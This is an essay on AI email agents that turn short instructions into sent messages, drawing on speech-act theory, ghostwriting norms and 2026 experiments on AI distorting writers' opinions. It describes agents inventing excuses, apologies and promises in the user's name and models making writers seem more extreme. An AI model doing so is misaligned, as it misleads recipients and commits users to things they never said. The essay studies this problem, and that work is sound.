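# When AI agents write to others from a user's short instruction: faithfulness to what the user meant

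## What an agent adds when it writes from a short instruction

Software has long helped people write emails, first by correcting spelling, then by suggesting short replies, and more recently by drafting whole messages. Some AI systems now also send the messages they draft. A system that can take actions like sending a message, as well as produce text, is an agent. The user is the person who instructs the agent and in whose name the message is sent, and the recipient is the person who gets it. The user's instruction, often only a few words long, is the brief, and turning it into a full message is expansion.

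An agent saves the user typing by filling in what a short instruction leaves out. The message therefore contains things the user never wrote and perhaps never thought about, and the recipient will normally read all of it as the user's own.

*AI-Mediated Communication* (Hancock, Naaman and Levy, 2020) defines its subject as communication between people, through some medium, in which software "operates on behalf of a communicator by modifying, augmenting, or generating messages" to achieve communicative or interpersonal goals. This excludes a chat with Siri, which doesn't act on behalf of another person. Two of the dimensions the paper uses to compare such systems matter most here. Magnitude is how much the AI changes, from correcting a spelling to writing an entirely new message. Autonomy is how far it works without the sender's supervision. An agent that turns six words into a paragraph and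 sends it without the user reading it is near the high end of both. The standard example in 2020 was much more limited. Gmail's "smart reply" offers several suggestions, and the sender picks one and can edit it or ignore them all. *When AI Writes Your Email* (2020), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, still described sending with minimal human involvement as "down the line".

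### From the brief to the sent message

Suppose a user types "tell Dana I can't do Thursday". Before writing the message, the agent has to work out which Dana and which Thursday the user means, and what was planned for that day.

An agent writing from a short instruction needs context, and the user's mailbox is the obvious source. According to Google's help page, Gmail's "Help me write" feature takes details such as flight times, soccer schedules and hotel booking codes from the user's other emails and stored files without explicit instructions to do so. The feature drafts the email but leaves the sending to the user, and a "Sources" button lists the emails and documents behind a draft.

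Context rarely supplies everything a message needs, so the agent fills the remaining gaps. Messages that decline a meeting usually give a reason, so a model trained on many of them may well produce one even if the mailbox doesn't contain it. This makes the draft harder to check, because a user can trace a detail taken from an old email but has no source for a reason the model made up.

The agent also chooses a tone. According to Google's *Improvements To Help Me Write in Gmail* (2026), the feature can now match the tone and style of the user's earlier emails, and it has buttons that make a draft more formal, friendlier or shorter. Past emails are a reasonable guide, but the user may not want to sound the way they usually do when writing to a particular person. The agent also has to settle who gets the message. If the instruction gives only a first name, the agent has to find the address,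 and if the message is about a meeting that came up in a thread with six people, it has to decide whether to write to all six.

The last step is either review, in which the user reads and approves the message before it is sent, or autonomous sending, in which no one checks that particular message first. Anthropic's Claude can read, sort, forward and send Gmail messages, and as Vătu explains in *How to let Claude send emails for you* (2026), users can choose whether it must get their approval first. TechRadar's *I would rather use my own head than to let Claude reply* found users of Google's office software divided in August 2026 over the news that Claude could send without asking, and Egbon (2026), in *Claude can help manage your email inbox*, warned that letting it do so could create problems. Google's agent, Gemini Spark, keeps working while the user's laptop is closed, according to Google's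 *Introducing Gemini Spark* (2026), but Brown (2026), in *Gemini Spark is a 'proactive' AI agent to manage your Gmail*, reports the company's promise that Spark will not send emails automatically.

### Why the agent has to add something

If an agent tries to add nothing and sends Dana only the words "I can't do Thursday", the message still has a tone, brisk or cold depending on how Dana and the user normally write to each other. It also leaves Dana to guess whether the user wants another date.

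Part of the difficulty is that people can use the same words to do different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Speech Acts* gives the example "You'll be more punctual in the future", which could be a prediction, a command or a threat. "I can't do Thursday" could be a refusal, a hint that Friday would suit, or a report to a colleague drawing up a rota. Face to face, the user's voice would usually make clear which was meant. The philosopher J. L. Austin, whose lectures in *How to Do Things with Words* (1962) started the systematic study of such acts, remarked that writing reproduces tone of voice, cadence and emphasis only crudely. A writer therefore has to make up for them with more words, and an agent working from a brief chooses those words itself.

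The agent could ask the user instead. Rafi, Krishnamurthy and Balu (2025), in *Trustworthy LLM-Mediated Communication*, complain that senders have AI models expand a few points into long prose, which recipients then have AI models summarize. They propose a system that interviews the sender, marks gaps rather than filling them with inferences, and shows the sender a structured record of the answers to correct. Recipients then query that record. Their worked example is an academic paper, where the extra effort may be worthwhile. For the Dana brief, the system would ask several questions about a six-word instruction, and most people would rather write the email themselves.

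Google gives conflicting advice about how detailed a prompt should be. Its announcement of the new features invites users to "just type a short prompt" and delegate the draft, while its help page asks them to be as specific and detailed as they can. One of the help page's sample prompts, "Decline the meeting on Thursday", is hardly more detailed than the Dana brief. Short briefs will stay common because brevity is most of the appeal. The agent will add something to them, so it matters which additions the user has authorized, whether explicitly, through how the two people usually deal with each other, or because anyone giving such a brief would take them for granted. The greeting "Hi Dana" is clearly authorized, but other additions need discussion.

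### The Dana example

Say the agent sends a message with this content:

1. I can't make it on Thursday.
2. I have a prior engagement.
3. I'm so sorry to let you down.
4. I'd be glad to meet next week instead.
5. I'll send you the draft by Wednesday.

Only the opening sentence comes from the brief. The agent added the reason, the apology, the offer and the promise. Because these additions are polite and ordinary, a user skimming the draft might overlook them.

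They do different things, however. Austin started from the observation that someone who says "I promise" is making a promise, not describing one. Searle (1975), in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, sorted such acts into five classes. Two of these are directives, which try to get the hearer to do something, and declarations such as "I resign", which make something so by saying it. The other three cover nearly everything in the message. Assertions (which Searle calls "representatives") commit the speaker to something's being true and express a belief. Expressives, such as thanks and apologies, express a feeling about something. Commissives commit the speaker to doing something and express an intention. The belief, the feeling and the intention ought to be the user's. Based on six words from the user, the agent wrote the Dana message as if the user had all three.

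The agent asserts that the user will be absent on Thursday and that the user has a prior engagement. If the agent has picked the wrong Thursday, Dana cancels the wrong meeting, which is annoying but fixable. The claim about a prior engagement is worse. If the calendar contains one, the agent has disclosed something the user may have wanted to keep private. If it doesn't, the user has unknowingly told Dana something false, and will find out when Dana asks about the engagement.

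The apology is often harmless, since people apologise all the time without feeling very much. But Searle points out that a person who apologises for stepping on your toe is not claiming to have stepped on it; the apology takes that for granted. "Sorry to let you down" likewise takes for granted that the user had agreed to Thursday and is now failing to keep to it. Perhaps Dana only suggested the date, or has already moved this meeting twice and the user was hoping for an apology from Dana. In either case, the message implicitly concedes a point that the user might have wanted to dispute.

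That leaves the offer and the promise, which are commitments that others may hold the user to. Searle classes inviting as a directive, and "I'd be glad to meet next week" is partly an invitation, but it also binds the user. If Dana answers "Tuesday at ten", the user must turn up or back out a second time. The promise of a draft burdens the user most. Dana may plan around the draft or tell a manager that it is coming, and the user may have no time to write it before Wednesday.

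Commitments are also harder to undo. A speaker can withdraw a claim alone, but *Speech Acts* describes a promise as something the other person may allow the speaker to take back. So the user can correct the claim about a prior engagement in one embarrassing line, but needs Dana's agreement to get out of the Wednesday commitment. I would not treat commitments as always worse than false claims, since a false excuse about a death in the family could do more harm than a small promise.

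This gives no strict ranking, since an invented death in the family could do more harm than a small promise.

By Austin's reasoning, a user whose agent adds a promise to a message has promised nothing, because the user never said the words. Austin gives the example of an anxious parent who says "he promises, don't you Willy?" Little Willy must still say it himself if he is really to have promised. Austin does not accept a lack of intention as an excuse. When Hippolytus, in Euripides' play, pleads that his tongue swore but his heart did not, Austin answers that a promise made with no intention of keeping it is still a promise, though one made in bad faith. The user's case is different because Hippolytus spoke the oath himself.

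The parent talks about Willy in the third person, but the agent writes "I'll send you the draft" over the user's name, so to Dana it looks exactly like a promise from the user. Austin notes that a signature ties written words to a person as a voice ties spoken ones. (Whether the promise legally binds the user depends on what authority the user gave the agent, or seemed to give it.) Austin also observes that "I shall be there" may be a promise, a statement of intention or a forecast, and that we can find out which by asking the speaker. If Dana asks which the user meant about Wednesday, the user can't honestly give any of these answers, because the user meant nothing by the sentence.

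### Who is speaking to Dana

In *Forms of Talk* (1981), the sociologist Erving Goffman argued that the word "speaker" conflates three roles. The animator produces the utterance, the author selects the sentiments and the words, and the principal is the person whose position the words establish, someone "who is committed to what the words say". In everyday talk one person usually fills all three roles, but Goffman lists many exceptions. When an interpreter translates a politician's speech that a speechwriter composed, the interpreter is the animator, the speechwriter is the author and the politician is the principal.

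In the Dana message, the user is always the principal. The agent is the animator if it sends the message, but if the user reads the draft and sends it, the user is arguably the animator. The agent mainly affects authorship, which the brief splits between them. The user selected one sentiment, that Thursday is off, and the agent selected the other four and nearly all the wording.

When an agent sends a message autonomously, the user may be the only party to the exchange who has not read it, whereas a politician with a speechwriter reads the speech at least when delivering it.

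Hancock and colleagues use "principal" in a related sense, for the human who delegates some authority to the AI. Anyone who delegates has to worry about whose interests the delegate serves. In the Stanford article, Hancock asks whether an agent that belongs to Google might have an interest adverse to the user's. The article compares this to Cyrano de Bergerac, who writes love letters to Roxane for another man while wanting Roxane for himself. A milder conflict could explain the apology to Dana. If a developer has tuned the agent to produce messages that people find pleasant, the agent may have added the apology for that reason, and the user's relationship with Dana may have had little influence.

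### Three standards of faithfulness

Faithfulness to the user can mean at least three things. It can mean following the words of the brief, so that the message contains what the user typed and nothing else of substance. It can mean following the user's intent, which includes things the user meant to convey but didn't type. Or it can mean writing a message the user would approve after reading it. Often the same message meets all three standards.

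But these standards can easily give different results. Suppose the user has no prior engagement, is tired of the whole project, and hopes the meeting will be quietly dropped if Thursday falls through. Judged by the words of the instruction, only the message's opening sentence is faithful. This standard is easy to apply, but it treats welcome and damaging additions alike, and it doesn't help when the user typed Thursday but meant Tuesday.

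Judged by the user's intent, the worst line is arguably the offer to meet next week, since the user hoped to avoid another meeting. If the user had wanted to reschedule, the same line would have been faithful, even though the instruction would have been identical. Intent also defines drift, which is any difference between what the user meant to convey and what the message conveys. Drift in content can be an addition, an omission or an alteration. Someone who knows what the user meant can score a message for it part by part, but the agent has only six words and a mailbox to go on.

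Suppose the user now reads the draft. They immediately delete the promise about Wednesday. But the opening sentence looks curt by itself, the prior engagement is a convenient excuse, and deleting a friendly offer to meet feels rude once it is written, so the user approves the message with the reason, the apology and the offer still in it. The message now passes the approval standard, but it fails on intent because it invites Dana to the meeting that was supposed to lapse. It also falls far short on the words of the brief.

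The user's approval still matters a lot, because the user has read the sentences and adopted them, and people are entitled to change their minds about what they want to say. But it is weaker evidence of what the user wanted beforehand, because it depends on what the agent drafted. If the agent had left out the offer, this user probably wouldn't have added one. Approval also doesn't help Dana, who gets a false excuse whether or not the user approved it.

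When an agent sends messages autonomously, the user doesn't read them first, so applying the approval standard means guessing what the user would have accepted. The agent can safely guess that the user would accept "Hi Dana", but offering a draft by Wednesday requires guessing whether the user has time to write it.

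## What ghostwriters, secretaries and interpreters may add

People wrote in other people's names long before software could. In ancient Athens, Lysias wrote courtroom speeches for litigants to deliver as their own, and 35 of some 200 survive, according to *Ghostwriting and the Ethics of Authenticity* (Knapp and Hulbert, 2017). Several occupations now put other people's messages into words, and their conventions differ a great deal. A speechwriter may invent a joke for a client, but a court interpreter may not even correct a witness's grammar. For each occupation, it helps to ask whether the writer may add facts or feelings or make commitments, and whether the audience must know that someone else chose the words.

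### Ghostwriters and their clients

Knapp and Hulbert define ghostwriting as writing material that someone else will take credit for, when both agree that the writer will stay invisible. Because of that agreement, it isn't ordinarily plagiarism. Clients contribute widely varying amounts. For his first inaugural address, Abraham Lincoln rewrote a few flowery lines from William Seward, his secretary of state, into the passage about "the better angels of our nature". By contrast, the chief executive of a $50 billion company gave a talk on ethical issues in her industry from a text she had never seen, because her speechwriter had finished it late.

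Most speechwriters would regard the chief executive's talk as a failure. *The ethics of speechwriting in the contemporary practice of the profession* (Świątczak-Wasilewska, 2024) reports a survey of twenty speechwriters, most of whom worked for governments. The writer for a Swedish prime minister described hours and hours of dialogue about what the prime minister wanted to say and how. Others thought that ethical problems start when writer and speaker work together too little. The respondents were defending their own livelihood, so the survey is better evidence of what speechwriters consider good practice than of what usually happens. But according to research that the paper cites, presidents since Lyndon Johnson's time in the White House have relied on specialist writers with weak links to policy, who often know too little about it to write accurately.

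A ghostwriter may include facts in the text, but the client is supposed to supply them or at least check them. The firm Gotham Ghostwriters worries that if the writer corrects a client's mistake, readers may think the client is better informed than he is. It also worries that the writer may be helping a client to lie if the writer mentions that he often forgets his wedding anniversary and the client changes this to say that he always remembers it.

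Writers have more freedom with feelings. They try to reproduce the client's voice, a skill that ancient rhetoricians called ethopoeia, or character-making. Bruss (2011) explains in *Ghosting Authenticity* that its main aim is plausibility, meaning that the words should suit the person speaking. One atheist writer in Świątczak-Wasilewska's survey had ended a speech for someone else with an appeal to God. That seems unobjectionable if the speaker believes in God. But a plausible sentiment isn't necessarily one the speaker has, and often only the speaker can tell.

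Commitments get more checking, at least in government. A president's speech can affect policy at home and abroad in ways that one or two writers can't fully foresee, so other people read and revise the drafts. The audience hears nothing about the writing or revision. When asked whether he had written John F. Kennedy's line "ask not what your country can do for you", Kennedy's speechwriter Ted Sorensen reportedly replied, "Ask not." *Wordsmiths and the Business of Rhetoric*, which retells the story, describes speechwriters in Goffman's terms as authors but neither animators nor principals.

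### Secretaries, interpreters and medical writers

Secretaries have traditionally drafted routine letters for an employer to sign, a small-scale form of ghostwriting. When the employer is away, the secretary may sign instead, and business etiquette is to mark the signature, usually with "p.p." (*per procurationem*, roughly "through the agency of"). The letter still states the employer's position, but the recipient can see that someone else signed it. Under Britain's Bills of Exchange Act 1882, a p.p. signature on a cheque or similar document also serves as notice that the signer has only limited authority, and it binds the employer only if the signer stayed within that authority.

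The note "dictated but not read" means that the employer spoke the words, the secretary typed and sent them, and the employer never checked the result. If something looks odd, the recipient knows to suspect the typing. Some people find the note rude because it implies that the sender had no time for them, but it accurately describes what the sender did and didn't do. The note doesn't entitle a secretary to make up a fact or a promise. But a secretary who has worked for someone for years knows which apologies and small promises the employer would make, and what the secretary may add probably depends more on the employer's trust than on any written rule.

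Interpreters work under much stricter rules. Codes for court interpreters forbid adding, omitting or altering anything. The rule applies to meaning rather than individual words, so an interpreter can replace an idiom with an equivalent one, but must keep the witness's "I", hesitations, rudeness and evasive answers. One reason is that the court may judge the witness by these details. Another is that a witness who doesn't speak the language of the court usually can't tell whether "I think so" has become "yes", whereas a politician can read a draft and strike out a sentence.

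Medical journals regulate who gets credit for a paper. *Publication ethics*, from the manuscript-editing company AJE, explains that under the guidelines of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, writing or editing a manuscript does not by itself make someone an author. An author must also have contributed to the research and approved the final draft. A professional writer may still draft the paper, but the authors should acknowledge the help. Otherwise a drug company's writer could shape how a trial's results come across under a professor's name. AJE cites a survey that found ghost authorship in about a tenth of papers published in six medical journals in 2008. The professor's approval would satisfy most speechwriters, but it isn't enough for the journals, because readers use the names on a paper to decide how far to trust the data.

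On the four questions, the conventions compare roughly as follows.

| Writer | Facts | Feelings | Commitments | Must the audience know? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghostwriter | Yes, if the client supplies or checks them | Yes, if the client accepts them | May draft them; the client makes them by delivering the text | Custom does not require it |
| Secretary | Routine ones the employer would confirm | Ordinary courtesies | Only with the employer's authority | Yes, if the employer did not sign or check the letter |
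| Court interpreter | No | No | No | Yes; the interpreter works openly |
| Medical writer | Only from the study, with the authors' approval | Rarely relevant | Rarely relevant | Yes, through an acknowledgement |

### The defence of ghostwriting

Defenders of ghostwriting argue that the named person reads and adopts the text, and that the audience knows how such texts are written. A practitioner quoted in Platform Magazine argued that what matters is that the people who put their names on a text agree with it. Gallicano, Brett and Hopp (2013), in *Is Ghost Blogging Like Speechwriting?*, surveyed 291 public relations practitioners about blogs that someone else writes for a named author without telling readers. Of these, 71.1% supported the practice, provided that the ideas came from the named author and that author approved the text.

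People who approve ghostwritten work sometimes rely on others to check it. A reply to a reader in Language Log's *Academic ghostwriting* (2010) says that people who publish such work must take responsibility for it, but generally have assistants vet it.

It is harder to establish whether the audience knows. *Crafting a Public Image* (Riley and Brown, 1996) found that people recognise that certain individuals use speechwriters in certain circumstances. This supports the defence for a president's televised address, but not for every text that carries somebody's name. People can also know about a practice and still dislike it. *What Do Blog Readers Think?*, a survey about ghostwritten blog posts and comments, found that some readers objected, including readers of nonprofit organisations' blogs.

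Świątczak-Wasilewska also cites Tarver, a writer on speechwriting, who thought that most speeches would be much less effective if the speaker closed by thanking the speechwriter. This is awkward for the defence, because the thanks should do no harm if audiences really took speechwriters for granted. Perhaps people know about speechwriters in general but forget about them while listening, in which case the speech works partly because they forget.

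In 1961, Ernest Bormann made the classic objection that ghostwriting is deceitful and akin to plagiarism, because a ghostwritten speech does not represent the speaker's own honest ability. Speechwriters in Świątczak-Wasilewska's survey dismissed this as "ridiculous" and "stupid", although their professional association acknowledged in the code of ethics it adopted in 2020 that speechwriting will always be "ethically fraught". One respondent compared writing your own speech to taking out your own gall bladder. But people judge speakers by their speeches, and they don't treat an operation as a sign of the patient's skill.

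How much ghostwriting matters depends on what the audience wants to find out. The politician Dennis Kucinich, who criticised rival candidates for using ghostwriters on their campaign books, asked, "If a president has a ghostwriter, who's the president?" Deborah Brandt's article *Who's the President?* (2007) takes up his question. According to *Brandt and Ghostwriting* (2012), a blog post that quotes Kucinich and summarises the article, Brandt argues that writing confers status as well as displaying it, so a candidate can make a name with a book that someone else wrote. Voters might reasonably answer that they want a president who chooses good policies and don't much mind who chooses the wording.

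In a condolence letter, the effort is much of what the reader values, and approving a draft takes hardly any. Sincerity is a harder case because people can write insincere letters without help, but a ghostwriter makes it easier to send warm words without feeling anything. Knapp and Hulbert describe a meeting of British speechwriters at which several presenters explained how to help clients seem authentic, and apparently no one asked whether this might be inauthentic. A client who adopts a text takes responsibility for what it says, but adopting it doesn't make it better evidence of the client's work, skill or feeling.

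### When another's words count as yours

A ghostwriter's sentence becomes the client's when the client reads and adopts it, but a spokesperson who answers an unexpected question at a press conference commits someone who has never seen the words. The philosopher Kirk Ludwig, in *Proxy Assertion*, describes this as one person, the principal, asserting something through another, the proxy. The principal must have authorised the proxy to speak, and the audience must understand the arrangement and know who holds the role. The proxy's words then commit the principal just as the principal's own would, even if the principal is asleep at the time. On Ludwig's view, if Nixon's spokesman said something on Nixon's behalf that both men knew to be false, Nixon was the liar.

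A spokesperson often chooses her own words, and Ludwig thinks the principal is then responsible for the gist of what she says. The principal may disown details more specific than anything he intended, as well as anything that exceeds her instructions. If she has a script, he may disown whatever she adds to it. But if he clearly knows what she said and doesn't disown it when he has the chance, people will often take him to endorse it.

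By this reasoning, the user could disown the promise to send Dana a draft by Wednesday, because they authorised the agent to pass on only one piece of news, and the promise isn't a detail of that news. But they would have a weaker case if they found the message in the sent folder on Monday and said nothing until Thursday.

A user who gives a broader instruction can disown less of what the agent writes. *Proxy Agency* (Ludwig, 2017) gives the example of an investor who grants someone a power of attorney to manage a portfolio. The investor counts as buying and selling the shares, but doesn't intend the particular trades. A user who says "deal with my inbox" is closer to the investor's position than one who says "tell Dana I can't do Thursday", because they authorise more messages without intending each one. However, *Proxy Responsibility* (Garcia-Godinez, 2026) argues that an action belongs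 to the principal only if the proxy stays within the power the principal granted.

A more basic problem is that Dana doesn't know a proxy wrote the message. When Barack Obama's spokesman Kevin Lewis denied that Obama had ordered surveillance of any US citizen, he referred to Obama by name. If he had said "I", as Ludwig points out, people would have thought he meant himself. The agent writes "I" and means the user. An interpreter also says "I" for someone else, but the listeners know who is interpreting. A ghostwriter writes "I" for a client, but the client then delivers the words. If the agent sends the message on its own, nobody has adopted the words, and nobody has told Dana that an agent is writing for the user.

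The philosopher Jennifer Lackey thinks Ludwig asks too much of the audience. If a police department appoints a woman as its spokesperson and sexist listeners ignore her, she is still its spokesperson. Ludwig replies that the wider community sustains the legal arrangements under which the department appointed her, whatever those listeners think. Dana's case differs because the sexist listeners at least know what role the woman claims. But if Lackey is right that authority is enough, the news about Thursday is the user's own assertion whether or not Dana knows about the agent. This wouldn't make the promise the user's, because the agent had no authority to make it.

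It is also unclear whether an AI system can be a proxy. Garcia-Godinez requires proxies to be capable of intentional action, to accept their role, and to be more than instruments. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, consider proxy assertion as one explanation of what chatbots do when they appear to assert things. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that treating chatbots as proxies leaves gaps in who is responsible for their statements. One could instead call the agent an instrument, like an automatic out-of-office reply, and treat everything it sends as the user's. But people normally write their own out-of-office replies, or at least read them, while a user may do neither with an agent's messages.

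### What changes when the writer is an AI agent

How much a ghostwriter may invent depends on how well they know the client. An agent with access to years of email may know a user's habits better than some White House writers knew the president's plans. But it often lacks the conversation in which the client explains what to say this time, and the mailbox mostly contains what the user said to other people on other occasions.

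The practice of having the named author review a draft applies better to AI agents. A user who reads the draft to Dana and presses send has adopted it, much as a minister adopts a speech by delivering it. But the practitioners whom Gallicano and colleagues surveyed also wanted the ideas to come from the named author, and most of the ideas in the Dana message came from the agent. By that standard, approving the draft isn't enough. Approval also means less if users change little of what an AI system gives them, and experiments can measure how much they change.

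The argument that audiences already know about ghostwriting is weakest for private messages. Its defenders developed it for busy public figures, and few people expect a colleague to have had help with a note about Thursday. Dana would probably take "I'm so sorry" as a sign of regret. If AI drafting becomes so common that recipients assume it, such messages will mislead fewer people, but apologies will also be less convincing, even from users who wrote every word themselves.

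The usual justification for ghostwriting depends on the person it speaks for reading the text, so it fails when an agent sends messages autonomously. Knapp and Hulbert tell how Warren Harding, campaigning for president in 1920, realised partway through a speech that he disagreed with it. He told the crowd that he hadn't written it, had never seen it before and didn't believe what he had just said. Harding could correct the speech because he was there delivering it, but the user won't be there when Dana reads the message.

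The user dictated only six words of such a message, so "dictated but not read" doesn't quite describe it. A court interpreter's situation is closer, because the witness also can't check the words before other people act on them. Interpreters deal with this by adding nothing. An agent can't do the same, because even a greeting is an addition, but it could add the courtesies a secretary would and refuse, as an interpreter would, to make up a reason or a promise.

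## Experiments on opinions written up by AI

A ghostwriter's client takes responsibility for a text by reading and accepting it. This protects the client only if they notice where the text departs from what they think and act on it. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested whether people do this by having AI models write up the political opinions of 1,501 people in Britain. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) studied essays that people wrote with an AI model's help, and older essays that the researchers had models revise. Opinions suit such experiments because researchers can ask people what they think before a model writes anything.

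### A number, some bullet points or a whole paragraph

Röttger and colleagues recruited their writers through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and aimed to match the UK census on age, gender and race. Each writer received three political proposals at random from a pool of 100, balanced between left and right. One proposal in the pool was that the UK should make COVID-19 vaccination compulsory for everyone eligible. The writer rated their agreement from 0 to 100, gave at least two bullet points with their main reasons, and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words.

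An AI model then wrote a paragraph from just one of these: the writer's rating (a single number), their bullet points, or their full paragraph, which it had to "rewrite" or "improve" without changing the length. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 and ChatGPT-4o, and each writer worked with all three. The researchers asked each writer to edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected the writer's opinion, and then to choose between the edited paragraph and their own for explaining that opinion to someone.

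A separate group of 10,017 readers rated the paragraphs without knowing who had written them or that AI might be involved. Each reader rated ten paragraphs on 29 attributes, which covered the opinion, the quality of the writing and the writer's apparent traits, including mood and income. About ten readers rated each paragraph. The researchers define "distortion" as the difference between readers' ratings of the AI-assisted paragraphs and their ratings of the writers' own paragraphs.

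Distortion is close to drift but not the same, because people's own words don't always convey what they mean either. A clumsy writer may seem less knowledgeable than they are, and a model that tidies the prose might correct that impression. Röttger and colleagues therefore also compared readers' impressions with how the writers described themselves on the same questions, and found that AI assistance made the impressions less accurate.

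### What the writers let through

Writers who used AI seemed more confident and more extreme in their opinions. They also seemed more optimistic, less angry and better educated. Readers found them clearer and more knowledgeable, and thought they were more likely to come from a privileged background. The pattern was similar for all three models.

When asked about each of these changes in general terms, writers were happiest for AI to make them seem clearer and more relevant, and least happy for it to make them seem more extreme or less open to changing their minds. About 69% objected to AI making them look more extreme, and about 45% objected to it making them look more moderate.

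Yet the writers edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs and preferred the AI's text to their own in 63% of cases. The researchers had planned to measure how much of each paragraph writers changed, but edits were so rare and small that they instead recorded whether a writer had changed anything.

In some ways these writers were better placed to catch drift than most people who use an agent. They had just written the same opinion in their own words, so they could compare the AI's version with that, and they had been told to keep editing until it was right. But little depended on the result, because nobody was going to answer the paragraph or hold them to it. Röttger and colleagues accept that people may check more carefully when their job or a friendship is at stake, but still conclude that human review is at best a weak safeguard.

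Some writers who accept a more extreme paragraph may sincerely agree with it by then, rather than having overlooked the change. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) starts from experimental evidence that writing with AI can change the opinions people hold afterwards as well as the ones they express. The message would then meet the approval standard and perhaps even match what the writer now thinks, but it would still differ from what they meant when they gave the brief.

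### Does a longer brief help?

Distortion was much lower when the model was given the writer's full paragraph. On the 100-point scales, it averaged 10.5 points when the model was given only the rating and 10.2 when it was given the bullet points. With the full paragraph, the average was 6.0 points under one of the two instructions ("rewrite" and "improve") and 4.8 under the other.

Bullet points helped surprisingly little, even though they give the model a person's reasons for agreeing with a proposal, which a rating of 80 does not. Many of the scales, however, concern how the writer comes across, which depends a lot on wording, and bullet points leave nearly all the wording to the model. A full paragraph gives the model sentences to keep, but even then the models produced about half as much distortion as they did with only a number.

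Bullet points did worst on extremity. Perhaps this is because a list of reasons in favour of a proposal doesn't show how firmly the writer holds them, whereas a rating of 60 at least shows that the writer only leans towards it. If so, a user who wants to sound mildly opposed would do better to say "mildly" in the brief than to add more arguments, which could make the message harsher.

These figures don't cover invented facts. If the user adds "I'm at the dentist" to the brief about Thursday, the agent no longer needs to make up a prior engagement. That makes the message more faithful, but answers to questions about how confident or educated the user seems would barely change. So a few extra words in a brief may prevent a false excuse but still leave the message sounding like someone else.

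### Warnings and better prompts

Writers who dislike seeming extreme may accept AI text that makes them seem so because they don't know it has that effect. Röttger and colleagues tested this with 669 new writers. Most saw a pop-up warning before they could edit the AI's paragraph and again before they chose between the two texts, while a control group saw no warning. One version of the warning said that AI makes writing seem clearer and more relevant. Another said that it makes writers seem more extreme and less open to changing their views, and a third mentioned all four effects.

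None of the warnings significantly changed how often writers edited the text or which text they preferred. The warnings described a general tendency, so a writer who believed them would still have had to find the sentences responsible. The experiment doesn't show whether people would react more to a notice beside a particular sentence, such as "you didn't say this".

The researchers then tried to change what the models wrote, with another 769 writers and 2,543 readers. This time the models always worked from bullet points, and the researchers focused on extremity. Their simpler remedy was to add 113 words to the model's prompt. They told the model that AI writing assistance makes people seem more extreme and that most writers dislike this, and asked it not to distort the writer's stance. This had no significant effect on how extreme the writers seemed.

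Telling an agent to stick to what the user meant may not fix drift, because the model might follow the instruction as well as it can and still misjudge how a paragraph will strike a reader.

### Choosing among several drafts

The other remedy, reranking, did work. The AI writes several drafts, and a separate system picks the one predicted to make the writer seem about as extreme as their own paragraph would have. The system relies on reward models, AI models trained to predict the scores people would give. Röttger and colleagues made two by training GPT-4.1 further on the ratings from their main study.

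1. The paragraph model learned to read a finished paragraph and predict where readers would place the writer's stance between 0 and 100. It trained on 6,756 paragraphs with their ratings.
2. The bullet model learned to read only a writer's bullet points and predict where readers would place that writer after reading the paragraph the writer wrote unaided. It trained on 3,378 examples.
3. When a new writer supplied bullet points, the AI wrote two sets of five candidate paragraphs.
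4. The paragraph model predicted a stance for each candidate, and the bullet model predicted one for the paragraph the writer would have written. Call these predictions *p* and *b*.
5. The system worked out how much more extreme each candidate was than the writer's own text, with 50 as the neutral point: *δ* = |*p* − 50| − |*b* − 50|.
6. It multiplied the size of *δ* by 0.688 if the candidate was too extreme and by 0.448 if it was too moderate, and chose the candidate with the lowest result. The weights reflect the shares of writers who had objected to each kind of change.

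Suppose the bullet model predicts that readers would place the writer at 70, which is 20 points from neutral. A candidate at 76 is 6 points too extreme and scores 6 × 0.688, or about 4.1. A candidate at 62 is 8 points too moderate and scores 8 × 0.448, or about 3.6. The system picks the candidate with the lower score, here the milder one, even though it is further from the target, because more writers mind seeming too extreme than too moderate.

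The formula would give a perfect score to a candidate at 30, which is also 20 points from neutral but supports the other side. This does no harm as long as the AI reliably takes the side given in the bullet points.

Without any remedy, AI assistance made writers seem 7.4 points more extreme. Reranking reduced this to 3.4 points, a cut of 54.6% before rounding. Individual predictions were less reliable than this average result. On examples it had not seen in training, the bullet model was off by an average of 9.28 points, more than the shift it was meant to correct. The method also needed thousands of rated paragraphs on known political questions, and no comparable ratings exist for how Dana reads her email.

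Reranking also made the AI's paragraphs less popular with writers, who preferred them to their own in 58.9% of cases without a remedy but in only 48.8% with reranking. The reranked drafts made writers seem less extreme, but they also did less to make them seem confident, clear and knowledgeable. AI's boost to perceived confidence shrank by 27.3%, and its boost to clarity by 26.9%. Readers evidently judge these traits together, because someone with a strong opinion also tends to come across as confident and clear. The more closely readers' ratings of another trait matched their ratings of extremity, the more reranking weakened AI's effect on that trait.

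Röttger and colleagues suspect that the distortions come from training models to produce text that human raters like, since raters may favour answers that sound well informed, confident or upbeat. If that is right, developers who make their writing assistants more faithful may also make them less popular. Röttger and colleagues expect developers to have little incentive to improve faithfulness unless someone finds a way to separate the changes users enjoy from the ones they dislike.

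Giving people smaller pieces to check might help. Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*, observed that models tend to scatter changes through a text and alter its meaning, while human editors make self-contained changes that preserve it. They trained a model to suggest edits sentence by sentence, so that the writer can accept or reject each one. After several rounds of editing, the arguments were almost as appropriate in tone as after a full rewrite. But this method requires an existing text, which a user who gives only a short instruction hasn't written.

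How people work with the AI may matter too. *Identifying a Level-up Pathway for AI-assisted Counterspeech through Elaboration* (2026) reports an experiment in which people wrote replies to posts sceptical of vaccines. With every form of AI help, people rated their replies as more effective, but less authentic in tone, than people writing alone rated theirs. Only those who co-wrote with an AI without guidance felt that their reply reflected their genuine thoughts less well, while guided co-writing had no significant effect on this. These are the writers' own judgements, which Röttger's results give some reason to distrust.

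### Readers trust the AI-assisted writer more

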